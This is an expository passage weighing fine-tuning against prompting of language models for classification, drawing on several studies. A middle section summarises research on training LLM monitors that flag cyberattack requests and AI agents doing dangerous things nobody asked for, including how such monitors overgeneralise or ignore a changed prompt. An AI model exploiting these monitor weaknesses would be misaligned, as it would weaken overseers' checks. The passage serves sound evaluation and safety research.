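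Bucher and Martini point out that researchers still need labelled texts to check a prompted model's accuracy, whichever prompt they use. Annotators who have to learn a difficult codebook need the same weeks of practice whether they label 300 test passages or 2,000 training passages, so prompting saves a smaller share of their time than the labelling hours alone suggest.

### Training on reasons as well as labels

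Attempts to combine the methods, by fine-tuning a model on expert labels and having it reason before it answers, have had mostly disappointing results so far.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to separate spam and phishing emails from legitimate ones. They trained one version of each model on labels alone and another to name warning signs, such as threats, unexpected attachments or requests for passwords, before giving the label. The table shows F1 on a mixture of old and recent emails.

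| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on labels | Trained on reasons and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.588 | 0.665 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.502 | 0.913 | 0.705 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 0.705 | 0.838 | 0.757 |

Mistral scored 0.757 after training on reasons, the highest of the three models but 8 points below its score after training on labels alone. Gemma's score fell by 21 points in the same comparison. Bobe and colleagues nevertheless say that Mistral was the only model to benefit clearly from training on reasons.

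Llama's F1 rose by 6 points, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 57%. Its precision was 99.9%, which suggests that it rarely chose the wrong label, because in a task with two labels every wrong choice lowers the precision of the label chosen. The program probably found no readable label in about four in ten replies and counted those as errors. If so, the reasons may not have hurt Llama's judgement, and a better rule for extracting answers might have recovered most of the loss.

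The labels in these datasets are also unreliable. The team's best model confidently predicted a different label for 18% of the examples, and one dataset label marked a classic advance-fee scam as legitimate. A model that has to learn reasons for a wrong label learns from both the label and the faulty reasons, although nobody has measured how much this mattered here.

### Switching on reasoning after fine-tuning

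In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA to assess a tutor's reply to a student who has made a mistake in maths. The models answer yes, no or "to some extent" to four questions: whether the tutor noticed the mistake, located it, gave useful guidance, and gave the student something to do next. The team had about 2,000 training examples per question.

One of the models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, has a thinking mode. The table shows its macro F1 for classifying whether the tutor noticed the mistake.

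| Training | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned with 1,000 extra synthetic examples | 0.70 | 0.72 |

With thinking on, the fine-tuned model left its reasoning empty and then solved the student's maths problem, no longer following the instruction to end with a label. Its scores on the other three questions fell to between 0.24 and 0.29. It could still judge tutors, since it scored 0.72 with thinking off.

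Adding 1,000 synthetic examples of the rarer labels, written by the same Qwen3 model, fixed the problem. Even then, the model scored only 0.72 with thinking, the same as it had without thinking or extra data. Bhalerao and colleagues conclude that reasoning was more useful for writing training examples than for classifying.

A prompted model still led on two of the four questions. In an earlier test by another team, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples in its prompt, scored 0.68 on locating the mistake, while the best fine-tuned system scored 0.57. It also led on guidance, by 0.67 to 0.59. Fine-tuned systems led by 0.77 to 0.62 on noticing the mistake and by 0.69 to 0.56 on next steps. Locating the mistake requires working through the mathematics, which a strong reasoning model does well and a small amount of labelled data can't teach.

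### Training on one task and classifying another

Fine-tuning would need much less labeling if labels for one task also helped with the next. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested this with yes/no questions and three sizes of Qwen3. Each training example had its own instructions, a text and a one-token answer, with no written reasoning.

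A model trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks also got better at judging, from different texts, whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested. It gained 75% as much as it would have from training on the second task directly. Training on more distant tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, generally helped less.

Adding labels from a related task to those for the target task also helped. Performance kept improving even when the training data contained 14 cyberattack examples for every target-task example. A team with only a few hundred expert labels might therefore gain from adding a large existing dataset on a related question, though nobody has tried this with judicial reasoning.

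A model trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In training, it had learned a broader category than the one in the instructions.

The other failure occurred when the question changed but the kind of text did not. After the cyberattack training, Martin and Roger gave the model similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It still answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered the new question correctly before training. The model had learned to link that kind of text to one question and largely ignored the prompt. A model trained to label court paragraphs as formal or grand might likewise keep answering that question when a researcher asks which paragraphs cite a dictionary.

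General training in following instructions mostly fixed both failures with little loss of accuracy on the original task, but the order of training mattered. A classification example contributes one token to the training signal, while an ordinary instruction example contributes thousands. In one experiment, mixing 3,000 classification tokens with about 800 million others meant that the classification training had little effect. Doing the classification training first and the instruction training afterwards preserved nearly all of its benefit.

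### Label-only training can improve reasoning

Martin and Roger also asked their models to reason before answering, which the training had not covered. For this test they measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on cyberattack labels alone raised its AUC with reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94. The model got better at both spotting the relevant behaviour in a text and rating that behaviour as suspicious.

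This is the opposite of what happened with the tutor dialogues, even though both teams applied LoRA to Qwen3 models. The cyberattack model was trained on tens of thousands of examples, compared with about 2,000 for the tutor model, and had only two possible answers. Either difference could matter, as could details of the training. Together, the results suggest that fine-tuning on labels doesn't necessarily damage a model's reasoning, but that anyone who combines fine-tuning with reasoning should check the raw replies as well as the score.

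The transfer also works without human labels. Martin and Roger had the model label texts while reasoning, trained it to give those labels without reasoning first, then repeated the process with the improved model. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. This works only when the model's reasoning is mostly right to begin with, because a model that misunderstands a category will learn from its own wrong labels.

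### What a prompt does better

The clearest advantage of prompting is that nobody has to label a training set. The 2024 comparison with one example per label showed that prompting outperforms fine-tuning when labels are very scarce. However, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* warns that refining prompts and checking their output for weeks can take as much work as labelling data and fine-tuning a model.

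A prompt is also easy to revise. The law students' codebook changed several times as they discussed difficult paragraphs. A researcher who moves the boundary between "formal" and "none" can change a sentence in the prompt and rerun it the same day. With a fine-tuned classifier, the researcher would have to find and correct the affected training labels, then train again. The French-user experiment shows that describing the new category to the fine-tuned model without retraining it may not work.

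Prompts are especially useful early in a project, while the categories are still changing. A model's labels for a few hundred passages can show where a definition is ambiguous before anyone pays experts to apply it to thousands.

Written reasons can help in the same way. A fine-tuned encoder gives a label and a probability, while a prompted model can also name the sentence it relied on. The experiments with shuffled examples showed that a plausible reason is weak evidence that the label is right. But if the model cites a rule missing from the codebook or treats a past illness as current, a researcher can see from its reason what to change in the prompt.

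Prompting is still weak in that results depend on wording and format. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether contract clauses contain a promise not to sue. With a standard prompt that included examples, the model answered yes to nearly everything and was right 53.9% of the time. With only the rule, the clause and the question, it was right 92.9% of the time.

*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) argues for prompting in social science and reports the same kind of instability. In tasks such as sorting the titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics, results varied with the prompt, the task and the model. It recommends a separate validation test for every new use.

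Researchers can also divide the work between a prompted model and people. Jev gives a confidence score with each answer, so Šuppa and Kopčan accepted only answers that scored above a threshold, which they set using labelled texts. On three of the six test sets where Jev had fallen short of the published accuracy without the threshold, the accepted answers usually matched it and covered 41–87% of the items. Experts would have to label only the rest.
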